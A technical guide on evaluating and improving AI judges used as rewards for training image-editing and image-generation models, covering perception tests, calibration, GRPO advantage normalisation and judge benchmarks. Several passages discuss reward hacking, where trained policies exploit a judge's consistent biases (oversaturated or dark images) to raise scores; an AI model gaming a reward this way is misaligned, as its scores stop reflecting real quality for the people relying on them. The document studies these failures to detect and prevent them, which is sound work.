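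In 14 pairs, the judge scored the good edit higher even though it answered the direct question incorrectly. It may have guessed or picked up some other cue, so these pairs shouldn't count as evidence that it can detect the fault.

The designer should look at the ties before choosing a remedy. In 22 of the 32 pairs where the judge detected the fault but didn't score the good edit higher, both edits got the same score. The judge may have taken the fault into account and still rounded both edits to the same number. The designer can check this by scoring the tied pairs several more times and averaging the results. If the good edit then scores higher in 12 of the 22, those 12 errors came from a score that was too coarse or too noisy. In the other 20 of the 32 pairs, the judge does seem to have ignored the fault.

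The designer can then break down the errors by fault to see what to fix. Suppose 17 of the 26 unseen faults are changed faces and 15 of the 20 ignored faults are shifted background colours. The designer could give the judge enlarged crops of the faces and have it describe the background colour of both images before scoring them.

Improving the judge's vision wouldn't be enough by itself. Of the 160 pairs for which this judge answered the direct question correctly, it ranked only 128 (80%) correctly. If it saw every fault but didn't get better at using what it saw, its accuracy would rise only from 71% to about 80%.

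The designer chose the faults, so these percentages don't estimate how often the judge will be wrong during training. A fault that the judge always misses does little harm if the policy almost never produces it.

### Remedies

Researchers have tested three main remedies: making the judge locate the edited regions, training it on altered answers, and having a second call check its claims.

SpatialReward uses the first of these. It first draws boxes around the regions it judges to have been edited, giving each a label and coordinates. It then writes its reasons, citing the relevant box before it describes each region and adding a special marker before it assesses the whole picture. It scores instruction-following and preservation last. Long and colleagues intend the citations to make the judge refer back to the pixels and base its descriptions on them rather than on prior expectations.

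SpatialReward's training set had about 260,000 examples. A large vision-language model drew the boxes, and stronger judges wrote the reasons and scores. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged edits of people using close-up crops, and GPT-5 judged edits of other objects using images with the boxes drawn on them. The large model then rewrote the reasons to cite the boxes and discarded examples in which the reasons and boxes disagreed. A final stage of reinforcement learning used 7,000 difficult examples, and Gemini-3.0-Flash rated how consistent SpatialReward's assessments were.

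Long and colleagues measured the contribution of each step by its accuracy on overall quality:

| Judge | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| EditScore-8B | 0.690 |
| Fine-tuned without boxes | 0.743 |
| Fine-tuned to predict boxes | 0.761 |
| Fine-tuned to cite the boxes in its reasoning | 0.778 |
| With reinforcement learning added | 0.803 |

The boxes raised SpatialReward's accuracy from 0.743 to 0.778, which means it judged about 43 more of the benchmark's 1,238 pairs correctly. Half of this gain came from predicting the boxes and half from citing them. The boxes explain less than a third of SpatialReward's advantage over EditScore-8B. The largest part, from 0.690 to 0.743, was present without boxes and probably came from better training data or a different base model.

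The comparison also uses overall quality, so it doesn't show how much the boxes helped with judging preservation, where the perception gap should be widest. The finished SpatialReward scored 0.672 on preservation, compared with 0.594 for EditScore-8B and 0.669 for GPT-5. That is a real improvement for a small model, but SpatialReward still misranks or ties about a third of pairs.

The judge draws boxes where it identifies an edit, so it can easily leave out an accidental change elsewhere in the picture. It then has to catch that change in its overall assessment, without a box. Boxes therefore probably help most with faults in or near the region the instruction mentions.

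Park and colleagues trained their judge on about 3,000 sets of three answers to the same question: a correct one, one altered to include a visual error, and one altered to include both a visual error and faulty reasoning. The judge ranked the three answers and received a reward of 1 for the right order, 0 for the exact reverse, and 1/3 or 2/3 for orders in between.

The trained judge made fewer errors of both types than Flex-Judge, the model it started from. Errors on facts it had not seen fell from 9.4% to 6.7%, and errors on facts it had seen but not used fell from 14.1% to 7.6%. The training therefore seems to have taught the judge mainly to use what it could already see.

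It is less clear that the altered answers were responsible. In a separate comparison, Park and colleagues trained the same starting model on equal amounts of different data and measured how well its scores correlated with human scores:

| Training | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.404 |
| Ordinary preference pairs | 0.454 |
| Altered answers, in pairs | 0.458 |
| Altered answers, ranked in threes | 0.476 |

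Ordinary preference data produced most of the improvement. Replacing it with altered answers added only 0.004, and ranking three answers at once added another 0.018. But this benchmark covers many kinds of error, so there could be a larger effect on visual errors that the overall score doesn't show. Finding out would require running the minimal-pair test on the judge trained with ordinary preference data.

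A designer who trains a judge this way should also test it on faults made by a different method. Otherwise the judge might do well because it has learned to recognise how a particular model writes false answers.

*Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a checking step without changing the judge. The policy had to place an object from one picture into a scene from another, and the judge scored each result on five criteria, including how faithfully it reproduced the object and how naturally the object fitted into the scene.

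For each criterion, the judge wrote five short assessments, each with a score from 1 to 5. A second call, the verifier, checked the claims in all five against the images and rejected the assessments that the images didn't support. The criterion's score was the average of the remaining scores, or of all five if none remained. The reward was the geometric mean of the scores for the five criteria.

One example shows the benefit. The policy had put a watch on a runner's wrist with its face turned sideways, so the runner couldn't read it. Other ways of using the judge gave scores between 4.4 and 5, with praise for the lighting and smooth integration. Some of the five assessments contained the same praise, but the verifier rejected them and kept the criticism, which gave a final score of 3.

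Averaging without verification can't correct such errors if the judge keeps repeating them. Miao and colleagues found that a single assessment was valid 70% of the time. If errors were independent, at least one of five assessments should have been valid 99.8% of the time, but the figure was only 89% because the judge often repeated the same mistake. Agreement with human judgments was 0.659 with averaging alone and 0.707 with verification.

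The verifier was the same model as the judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, so it couldn't see the pictures any better. Verification probably works for the same reason that direct questions do. It is easier to check whether a watch face is turned sideways than to think of everything that might be wrong with a picture. Verification therefore suits faults that the judge can see but doesn't take into account. It is less likely to help with a fault that none of the assessments mentions, because the verifier has no claim about it to check.

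Verification had a small effect on the trained policy. Miao and colleagues trained one policy with verification and one without, then scored both with Qwen3.5-plus, a different model from the training judge. With verification, the overall score rose from 0.66 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score for how well the object fitted the scene rose from 2.52 to 2.63 out of 5. When the training judge did the scoring, the increase in the fit score was three times as large (3.99 to 4.32), which is a good reason not to rely on that judge to measure a remedy's benefit.

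Verification also takes 30 calls per image (five assessments and one check for each of five criteria), compared with two for EditScore. Miao and colleagues report almost no extra waiting time because the calls ran while other parts of training continued, but they still use computing capacity. A designer could avoid most of this extra computation by verifying only the criteria on which the minimal-pair test found problems.

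The results of that test therefore suggest where to start:

| Result of the test | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
| The judge can't answer the direct question | Larger images or crops, boxes, or a model with better vision |
| It answers correctly but ignores the fact in its score | A required description of the fact before the score, verification, or training on altered outputs |
| It gives both outputs the same score, but the average of several scores separates them | More passes or a finer scale |

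### How well the newest models see

Most of the judges in these studies are small or no longer current, so measuring the gap in the best models of late 2026 requires newer tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

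The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. But when a model had to answer four close variants of a question correctly on each of several tries, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

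The 73% is a share of the errors, which are rare. If the same share applies to the five best models, they got only about 1.5% to 3% of all prompts wrong because of perception on a single try. This rate may be lower in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed.

Such errors can still matter for a reward, because the policy can learn to exploit any that recur. The limited benefit of reasoning is also a reason not to rely on longer deliberation to fix the judge's vision. In a similar result from Miao and colleagues, the trained policy's overall score fell from 0.79 to 0.74 when they replaced their evaluator with a model that reasoned at greater length.

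*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) also found consistent weaknesses in current models. The test has 2,876 questions that people can answer easily, on tasks from reading text to following objects.

However, the best models already judge AI-generated images more accurately than individual experts do. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions about the content, quality, authenticity and safety of such images. Gemini-3-Pro was about eight percentage points more accurate than the best of five human experts, although most models were only about 60% accurate. A designer who can afford a frontier model as the judge can therefore expect it to miss fewer faults, but many training runs use smaller models to save money.

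All three tests ask direct questions, mostly about what an image shows. They measure whether a model can see a fact, not whether it would use that fact in a score or notice a difference between two images. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, show how much these abilities can differ. On the test by Zhao and colleagues, it correctly answered 87.14% of the questions about image content, compared with 80.58% for the best human expert. But when Long and colleagues used it without further training to judge how well edits preserved the source image, it scored the better edit higher in only 24.3% of pairs, though ties may explain much of that figure.

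## Checking whether the scores are fine enough to learn from

A judge that detects every fault and ranks the outputs correctly can still train the policy badly, because the group-relative advantage depends on the distances between scores as well as their order. A designer therefore also needs to know whether those distances reflect real differences in quality.

### Three meanings of calibration

People use the word "calibrated" for three different properties of a judge. First, its probabilities match frequencies, so 80% of the answers that a verifier gives an 80% chance of being correct are correct. Second, its scores are comparable between prompts, so a 7 for a new background means the same quality as a 7 for a retouched face. Third, the size of the gap between two outputs' scores within a group reflects how much the outputs differ in quality.

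Many calibration errors don't change the advantages that GRPO computes. Suppose a judge reports a + b × r instead of the correct score r, with the same a and the same positive b for the whole group. Subtracting the group's mean removes a, and dividing by its standard deviation removes b, so the advantages are still correct. For example, a verifier whose probabilities are all 0.2 too high produces the same advantages as an accurate one. Scores also don't have to be comparable between prompts, because GRPO only compares scores within a group. They do have to be comparable if the designer uses one acceptance threshold for every prompt or treats the average reward as a sign of progress.

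Uneven distances are not forgiven. Here is an invented group in which the judge gets the order exactly right but places the two middle outputs too close to the top:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real quality | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Judge's score | 2 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Advantage from real quality | −0.93 | −0.56 | −0.19 | +1.67 |
| Advantage from the judge's score | −1.57 | 0 | +0.39 | +1.18 |

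Output 3 is worse than the group's average, but training on this judge's scores would make the model more likely to produce it. This can happen even when the judge's pairwise accuracy is 100%.

### Small gaps and full-sized updates

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes any information about how large the differences in a group are overall. Suppose that a judge scores two groups of four edits on a 0–25 scale:

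| | Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal edits | 18.0, 18.1, 18.1, 18.2 | 0.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| Very different edits | 5, 15, 15, 25 | 7.07 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

A gap of 0.2 points, which may be trivial or random, moves the policy as much as a gap of 20. The effect is just as strong with whole-number scores. If seven of eight edits score 18 and one scores 19, the edit that scored 19 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer among eight in a mathematics problem. If it had also scored 18, the group would have contributed nothing to the policy update.

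*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its caption. One set of scores ranging from 0.360 to 0.390 and another ranging from 0.366 to 0.369 give identical advantages. The paper also observes that two widely used reward models, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, tend to give almost the same score to all images made from one prompt.

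Trainers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. This shrinks the advantages substantially only if the constant is about as large as the standard deviation. In the group of nearly equal edits, it would have to be about 0.07 to halve the advantages.

### The illusory advantage

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pref-GRPO* that "illusory advantages" cause reward hacking in text-to-image models. When the images in a group are similar, a pointwise judge gives them nearly equal scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns negligible gaps into large advantages, which train the policy to favor whatever trivial cue produced the gaps.

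They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open text-to-image model, on two pointwise judges. With HPSv2, the reward kept rising while the images became oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered, and training with it failed sooner. This fits the argument, but the two judges also differ in other ways.

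A group with tightly clustered scores causes an update of normal size, which is a problem because there is little or nothing to learn from it. Wang and colleagues derive a gradient proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation. That would make the update unusually large when σ is small, but only if the deviations from the mean stayed the same size. They shrink along with σ, so the mean of the squared advantages is always 1.

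Random gaps alone also can't explain reward hacking, since their effects partly cancel out over many updates. A drift towards dark images requires a judge that consistently scores darker images slightly higher. The division amplifies this preference by giving it full weight even in groups where nothing else separates the images.

Pref-GRPO addresses this by computing the advantages from win rates instead of scores. Wang and colleagues list the wider spread of win rates among the method's benefits, but dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels out that spread too. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, however similar the images are. Win rates therefore don't restore the missing information about how much the images differ in quality.

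Comparisons may still help, partly because they are often more accurate than separate scores. Also, an image that already wins every comparison gains nothing from an even higher score. In a group of eight, the top image's advantage can reach 2.65 with ordinary scores but only 1.53 when the comparisons produce a consistent ranking.

Wang and colleagues tested the policies on UniGenBench, a set of 600 prompts with specific requirements that Gemini-2.5-Pro checks one by one:

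| Reward | UniGenBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 |

Pref-GRPO beat the best pointwise reward by 5.84 points. Only 0.70 of those points came from converting the same judge's scores into win rates. The other 5.14 came with a switch to a judge that reasons about two images side by side. Wang and colleagues conclude that relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. Their sample images support this for the dark style, which mostly disappeared once win rates replaced scores, but the better judge explains most of the benchmark gain.

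Their automatic measures of image quality can't settle how much reward hacking remained. All four rated the oversaturated HPSv2 policy above the untrained model.

The method also tolerated random errors well. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the score fell only to 67.92. This doesn't test how the method handles a judge that consistently prefers the wrong images. With groups of eight, scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with groups of sixteen it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

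### Signal and noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give a more precise account of when the division does harm. They treat each score as the output's true value plus an error:

rᵢ = fᵢ + εᵢ

If the errors are unrelated to the true values, the variance of the scores is approximately the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. The division uses the square root of this total, so it doesn't distinguish between a group of very different outputs and a group of similar outputs with noisy scores.

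Suppose that a judge's errors have a variance of 1 in both of these groups:

| | Very different outputs | Similar outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true values | 9 | 0.25 |
| Variance of errors | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of scores | 10 | 1.25 |
| Share that is real | 90% | 20% |

With the division, each group's advantages have a total variance of 1. Of the combined variance of 2, 1.1 is signal and 0.9 is noise. Without the division, the signal totals 9.25 and the noise totals 2, so the signal is more than four times the noise. Leaving out the division gives more weight to the group whose outputs the judge can tell apart.

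Li and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Leaving out the division raised the model's win rate from 48.74% to 52.57% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on the creative-writing prompts of ArenaHard. It also improved the AlpacaEval results of two variants that rewarded diversity as well, though one of them lost 0.9 points on ArenaHard. GPT-4o judged all these tests.

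The division made little difference on mathematics problems, where a program gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. This fits the account, because a reliable checker adds almost no noise for the division to amplify.

### When a narrow spread slows learning

Noise can dominate a narrow spread of scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another problem with a narrow spread, which arises even when the scores contain no noise.

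Reward variance is the variance of the reward over the outputs that a policy is likely to produce for a prompt. If all these outputs earn nearly the same reward, shifting probability among them hardly changes the expected reward. The objective is then almost flat, so the policy has only a small gradient to follow.

Their main theorem gives a lower limit on training time. Let V be the starting policy's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

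V^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth of its value therefore raises the lower limit on training time tenfold, for both the gold measure and the judge's own score. A lower limit shows that low variance makes training slow, but not that high variance makes it fast.

The theorem assumes that the policy generates text token by token and maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty, with rewards in a fixed range. It also assumes that training takes infinitely small steps and uses the exact gradient over all possible outputs, whereas a real trainer estimates the gradient from a sample. The limit depends on the size of the desired improvement, the KL weight, the maximum output length and how strongly the model's parameters affect its predictions.

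Most importantly for GRPO, the theorem's objective doesn't divide the reward by its standard deviation. Multiplying every score by 0.1 cuts the variance to a hundredth and raises the theorem's limit about 4.6 times, but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also hold for trainers such as GRPO, but the proof doesn't cover this division.

Razin and colleagues prove two further results for simplified policies that have a separate adjustable parameter for each output. First, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it quickly. The accurate model ranks every output correctly but gives nearly equal scores to all the likely ones, while the inaccurate model gives a very high score to a single good output and misranks most of the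 rest. Second, because different policies produce different outputs, one reward model can be better than another for training one policy but worse for training a different policy.

To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A strong reward model served as the gold measure. They put all the rewards on a common scale, so that the variances measured how well each one separated the outputs. Four of the rewards show the contrast:

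| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| Model trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| Gold measure | 0.256 | 1.000 |
| Gold measure with its scores pushed closer together | 0.111 | 1.000 |

The last reward ranked every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model raised the gold score faster than training on the gold measure itself.

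After one pass, the gold-score improvement had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The comparison covered only a few rewards, and one was the perfectly accurate model that Razin and colleagues had deliberately made slow to learn from, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.940.

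Accuracy also mattered more as training continued. With imperfect reward models, the gold score levelled off sooner and could start to fall. Another experiment compared four public reward models. The one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own score, but not in the gold score, because its accuracy was low.

### A comparison of two annotators

Luo and colleagues present a result from image editing as support for this theory. They trained two EditScore-7B judges on the same images, one with scores written by GPT-4.1 and the other with scores written by GPT-5, and then used each judge to train OmniGen2:

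| | GPT-4.1's labels | GPT-5's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's accuracy | 0.705 | 0.755 |
| Standard deviation of the annotator's scores | 3.309 | 2.942 |
| Trained judge's accuracy | 0.637 | 0.638 |
| Standard deviation of the judge's scores | 2.868 | 2.533 |
| Policy's result, scored by GPT-4.1 | 6.375 | 6.292 |
| Policy's result, scored by GPT-5 | 5.834 | 5.768 |

GPT-4.1 was the less accurate annotator, but its scores were more spread out and led to a better policy. Luo and colleagues conclude that reward variance can matter more than the annotator's accuracy.

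However, the policy trained on the two judges' scores, not directly on the annotators'. The judges' accuracies differ by 0.001, or about one pair in 1,238, so GPT-5's greater accuracy had disappeared before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore compares two almost equally accurate judges with different spreads, and can't show that spread makes up for lower accuracy.

The difference between the policies is also small, at 0.083 points on a 10-point scale when GPT-4.1 does the scoring. Luo and colleagues don't test whether it is significant, but for another pair of policies on the same benchmark they report a difference of 0.282, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.108 to 0.452. If the uncertainty is similar here, the interval around 0.083 includes zero. That interval would still leave out chance variation between training runs, which only repeated runs can measure. GPT-5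 also scores the same policy higher, so GPT-4.1 wasn't simply rewarding a policy trained on its own preferences, but both evaluators assessed the same two training runs.

The proposed explanation also has a problem. Luo and colleagues used the version of GRPO that divides by the group's standard deviation, so stretching all of a judge's scores by 13% would produce exactly the same advantages. The wider spread could have helped only if it made ties less common or separated some edits more clearly relative to the noise, and the standard deviations in the table don't show whether it did either. The result is therefore only weak evidence that a wider spread helps.

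### How much of the spread is real

The two lines of research agree once the spread in scores is separated into signal and noise. A wide spread helps if it comes from differences in quality, and a narrow one can be enough if the scores are precise. Scores of 18.0, 18.1, 18.1 and 18.2 may rank four similar edits perfectly, or they may differ only by chance. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, learning depends on the share of the spread that comes from differences in quality. Without that division, the size of those differences also affects how fast the policy learns.

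A designer can estimate the real share by scoring each output several times, with the same prompt and settings as in training. Let K be the number of scores per output. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find the variance of the repeated scores for each output, and average it over the outputs. Call this W.
2. Average the scores for each output, and find the variance of these averages. Call this B.
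3. Subtract W/K from B. This removes the noise that is still left in the averages and gives an estimate of the real variance, S.

The share of the variance that reflects real differences is S / (S + W) for single scores, or S / (S + W/K) for averages of K scores.

In this invented example, the judge scored each edit four times. The variances divide by one less than the number of values, as is usual for samples:

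| | Similar edits | Very different edits |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for edit 1 | 17, 19, 18, 18 | 6, 7, 5, 6 |
| Scores for edit 2 | 18, 20, 17, 19 | 14, 16, 15, 15 |
| Scores for edit 3 | 19, 18, 20, 17 | 15, 13, 16, 16 |
| Scores for edit 4 | 18, 19, 20, 19 | 24, 23, 25, 24 |
| Averages | 18, 18.5, 18.5, 19 | 6, 15, 15, 24 |
| Variance between repeats (W) | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| Variance between averages (B) | 0.17 | 54.00 |
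| Estimated real variance (S) | −0.13 | 53.75 |

The averages give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41 in both groups. But for the similar edits, the averages differ by less than expected from noise alone, so the estimate of the real variance is slightly negative. This can happen by chance, and the estimate should count as zero. For the very different edits, about 98% of the variance of a single score is real.

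One group of four is far too small for a firm conclusion. A designer should use at least a hundred prompts, with outputs from the starting policy, and average S and W over the groups before calculating the share. The check is worth repeating with outputs from later in the run, because the policy's outputs may become more alike while the judge's noise stays the same.

The test needs a judge whose scores vary between calls. A reward model with a numerical output layer normally returns the same score every time for the same input, so W is zero even if the score is wrong. For such a model, the designer can make small edits to the image that shouldn't affect quality, such as saving it with slightly different compression, and measure how much the score changes.

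Repeated scoring also can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. If the judge always gives darker images an extra half point, that half point will look like a real difference. To check whether gaps reflect quality, the designer has to compare them with the gold measure. People can judge pairs of outputs without seeing the scores, and the designer can then sort the pairs by the size of the score gap. If people agree with the judge on 52% of pairs that are less than one point apart and 80% of pairs more than four points apart, the small gaps give almost no information about quality, since 50% agreement is what chance would produce. If the judge is a Bradley–Terry model, people should agree with it on 73% of pairs that are one point apart, as the model's formula predicts.

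### Averaging, rescaling and filtering

If much of the spread is random, the simplest remedy is to average several scores for each output. Averaging K independent scores divides the noise variance by K. In the earlier example of similar outputs, where only 20% of the variance was real, averaging four scores raises that share to 50%, and sixteen raises it to 80%.

Luo and colleagues measured what this costs on four H100 graphics processors:

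| Judge | Scores averaged | Pairwise accuracy | Images scored per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditScore-7B | 1 | 0.659 | 37.84 |
| EditScore-7B | 2 | 0.714 | 26.32 |
| EditScore-7B | 4 | 0.727 | 16.24 |
| EditScore-32B | 1 | 0.680 | 9.48 |
| EditScore-72B | 1 | 0.703 | 3.88 |

The average of four scores from the smallest judge was more accurate than one score from the largest, and the hardware could process about four times as many images this way. Four scores took less than four times as long as one because the judge read the images and instruction only once. Most of the improvement came from the second score. The policy also learned faster and ended up better when it trained on averages of four.

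When the outputs in a group are equally good, their whole-number scores sometimes all tie, and the group contributes nothing. Averaged scores almost never tie, so the division can turn a leftover difference of a quarter of a point into a full-sized update. Averaging therefore works best with a method that gives such groups less weight.

Leaving out the division does this, but then the size of the updates depends on the judge's scale. Sun and colleagues therefore divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's. If the batch contains only the two groups with scores of 18.0 to 18.2 and 5 to 25, the highest- and lowest-scored edits get advantages of about ±0.02 in the first group and ±2 in the second.

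This change requires scores to be comparable between prompts. If a judge uses the whole scale for changes of background but only a narrow part of it for retouched faces, the policy will learn mostly about backgrounds. Before making the change, a designer should compare the real variance for different types of prompt. If a type has a low real variance, the designer should check whether the outputs are truly alike or the judge is compressing its scores.

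Sun and colleagues also raise each deviation from the group's mean to a power greater than 1 while keeping its sign. With a power of 2, an output twice as far from the mean gets four times the advantage, so small gaps lose even more influence. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and positions, FLUX.1-dev scored 0.66 before training, 0.54 after ordinary training with the division and 0.67 with the new method. On long prompts from another benchmark, the new method scored 68.32 and ordinary training 65.72, both below the untrained model's 69.22. The experiments changed the division and the power together, so they don't show how much each contributed. The power also rewards extreme scores more strongly, which is risky if the judge's largest errors are overestimates.

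Another option is to discard groups whose scores are too close together. *UniWorld-V2* drops a group if its mean score is above one threshold and its variance is below another. A typical case is "change the car to red", where almost every attempt succeeds and the remaining differences in score mean little. Adding this filter raised the policy's score on an editing benchmark only from 7.74 to 7.76.

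Low reward variance can also be a sign that the training run is going wrong. In *UniWorld-V2*, the variance collapsed early when the judge had 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the policy trained on the smallest judge began to produce edits that departed from the source image. The variance stayed high with a judge of 32 billion parameters. *UniWorld-V2* concludes that larger judges keep the policy exploring. But the low variance could also be a result of the policy exploiting the judge, since a policy that has learned to produce whatever a weak judge likes will get uniformly high scores. Filtering out the low-variance groups would then make the exploitation harder to notice without stopping it.

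A fixed variance threshold can also let through a group of equally good outputs because one unusually high or low score lifts the variance, so the filter keeps some of the groups with the most noise. A more reliable rule is to score every output twice and keep the group only if both rounds rank the outputs in a similar order. The update can then use the average of each output's two scores.

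## Reading judge benchmarks and what they predict

Testing a judge on a policy's own outputs takes time and human labels, so designers usually narrow the candidates with published benchmarks first. A benchmark is a fixed set of outputs that people have compared or graded, and a judge's score is the share of those human verdicts it reproduces. What the score means for training depends on where the outputs came from, which comparisons the builders kept and how they ran the judge.

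### How a benchmark is built

Luo and colleagues built EditReward-Bench in the usual way. They collected instructions for 13 kinds of edit, from removing an object to changing a person's pose, and had 11 editing systems carry them out. Two experts working together then ranked five edits of each picture, putting edits of similar quality in the same tier. They ranked the edits separately on instruction-following, preservation of the source and overall quality.

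Each ranking was then split into pairs, with ties dropped. For example, if edit 3 is best, edits 1 and 2 tie for second, and edits 4 and 5 tie for last, the ranking gives eight pairs. The benchmark has 3,072 pairs: 944 for instruction-following, 890 for preservation and 1,238 for overall quality. The EditReward team published a different benchmark under the same name, so "EditReward-Bench" scores from different papers may not be comparable.

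Long and colleagues built MER-Bench to be harder. Each instruction asks for two to five changes at once, and the judge has to rank a group of edits. There are 600 groups, with 200 each of two, three and four edits. Five annotators sorted the edits into good, medium and poor, and each group of three has one of each. The groups of four add an edit that only the finer sub-scores separate from the others.

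*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks with 1,000 pairs each: generating images, editing them, producing text and images together, and reasoning about images. For the first three tasks, nine AI judges compared every pair twice, once in each order. Hu and colleagues discarded any pair on which at least 90% of these 18 verdicts agreed and asked three people to compare each of the rest. They then dropped the pairs that people disagreed about or found too close, which left about half.

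Discarding the near-unanimous pairs makes the benchmark harder, but it also hides mistakes that the judges share. If all nine judges prefer an edit because it is brighter, the pair is dropped before anyone can point out that the other edit is better. A policy could exploit this kind of error. Dropping the pairs that people disagreed on raised agreement among the annotators to 95.6%, so the human accuracy of over 90% that Hu and colleagues report applies only to clear cases. In training, the judge also has to score outputs that people would disagree about.

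RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025 as the successor to RewardBench, is a widely used benchmark for text. It tests reward models on skills such as following instructions, reasoning and safety. On most questions, the model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges that have a reference answer. Its main set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, and the judge marks each response separately. VerifyBench-Hard has 1,000 responses on which five strong models split three to two. *Omni-Reward* covers the widest range of material, with nine tasks across text, images, video, audio and 3D.

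### What guessing would score

A judge that guesses puts two edits in the right order half the time. Three edits have six possible orders and four have 24, so guessing succeeds 16.7% and 4.2% of the time. Here are some of Long and colleagues' results on MER-Bench:

| Judge | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
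| EditScore-8B | 61.0% | 34.0% | 10.0% |
| EditReward | 70.0% | 49.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 39.0% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 80.0% | 53.0% | 19.5% |
| SpatialReward | 78.0% | 49.5% | 21.5% |

SpatialReward correctly ordered 43 of the 200 groups of four edits, about five times as many as guessing would. This score understates how well it ranks edits, because swapping two neighbours fails the whole group even though five of the six pairs are still in the right order.

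Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, is a fairer measure. SpatialReward's tau on MER-Bench was 0.549, so about 77% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties, close to its 78% on groups of two. The group-relative advantage depends on all the scores in the group, so a mostly correct order still gives a useful training signal.

SpatialReward beats Gemini-3.0-Flash on groups of four by only four groups out of 200, which could easily be chance. Gemini-3.0-Flash has the highest average across the three columns, at 50.8%, where guessing would score 23.6%. SpatialReward comes second, whether its average is taken as the 48.3% that Long and colleagues report or the 49.7% calculated from its three results.

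Qwen3-VL-8B scored below chance in every column, probably because it gave many edits the same score.

A judge that accepts or rejects responses sometimes needs to be compared with a stronger baseline than chance. In VerifyBench-Hard, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%. Qwen3-32B scored 71.8%. It may still be much more useful than that baseline, but its accuracy doesn't show this. A designer needs to know its false-positive and false-negative rates.

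Qwen3-32B was also one of the five models that Yan and colleagues used to select the hard responses. The five split three to two on every hard response, so they can't have averaged more than 60% accuracy on the verdicts used for the selection. The model gpt-oss-120b, which wasn't used in the selection, scored 87.9% on the hard responses. On the main set, where the selection didn't put Qwen3-32B at a disadvantage, the two models scored almost the same, at 95.8% and 95.9%.

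### How much of a lead is chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of possible comparisons, so another sample would give a slightly different score. For an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times that. SpatialReward's accuracy of 0.803 for overall quality on EditReward-Bench comes from 1,238 pairs, so its standard error is 0.0113 and its margin about 2.2 percentage points. The interval runs from 78.1% to 82.5% and easily includes EditReward's 79.2%.

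The real margin is wider, because the pairs aren't independent. Up to ten of them come from one ranking of five edits, and a judge that misreads the source picture may get several wrong at once. If each ranking gives eight pairs and errors within a ranking have a correlation of 0.1, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, and the margin rises from 2.2 to 2.9 points.

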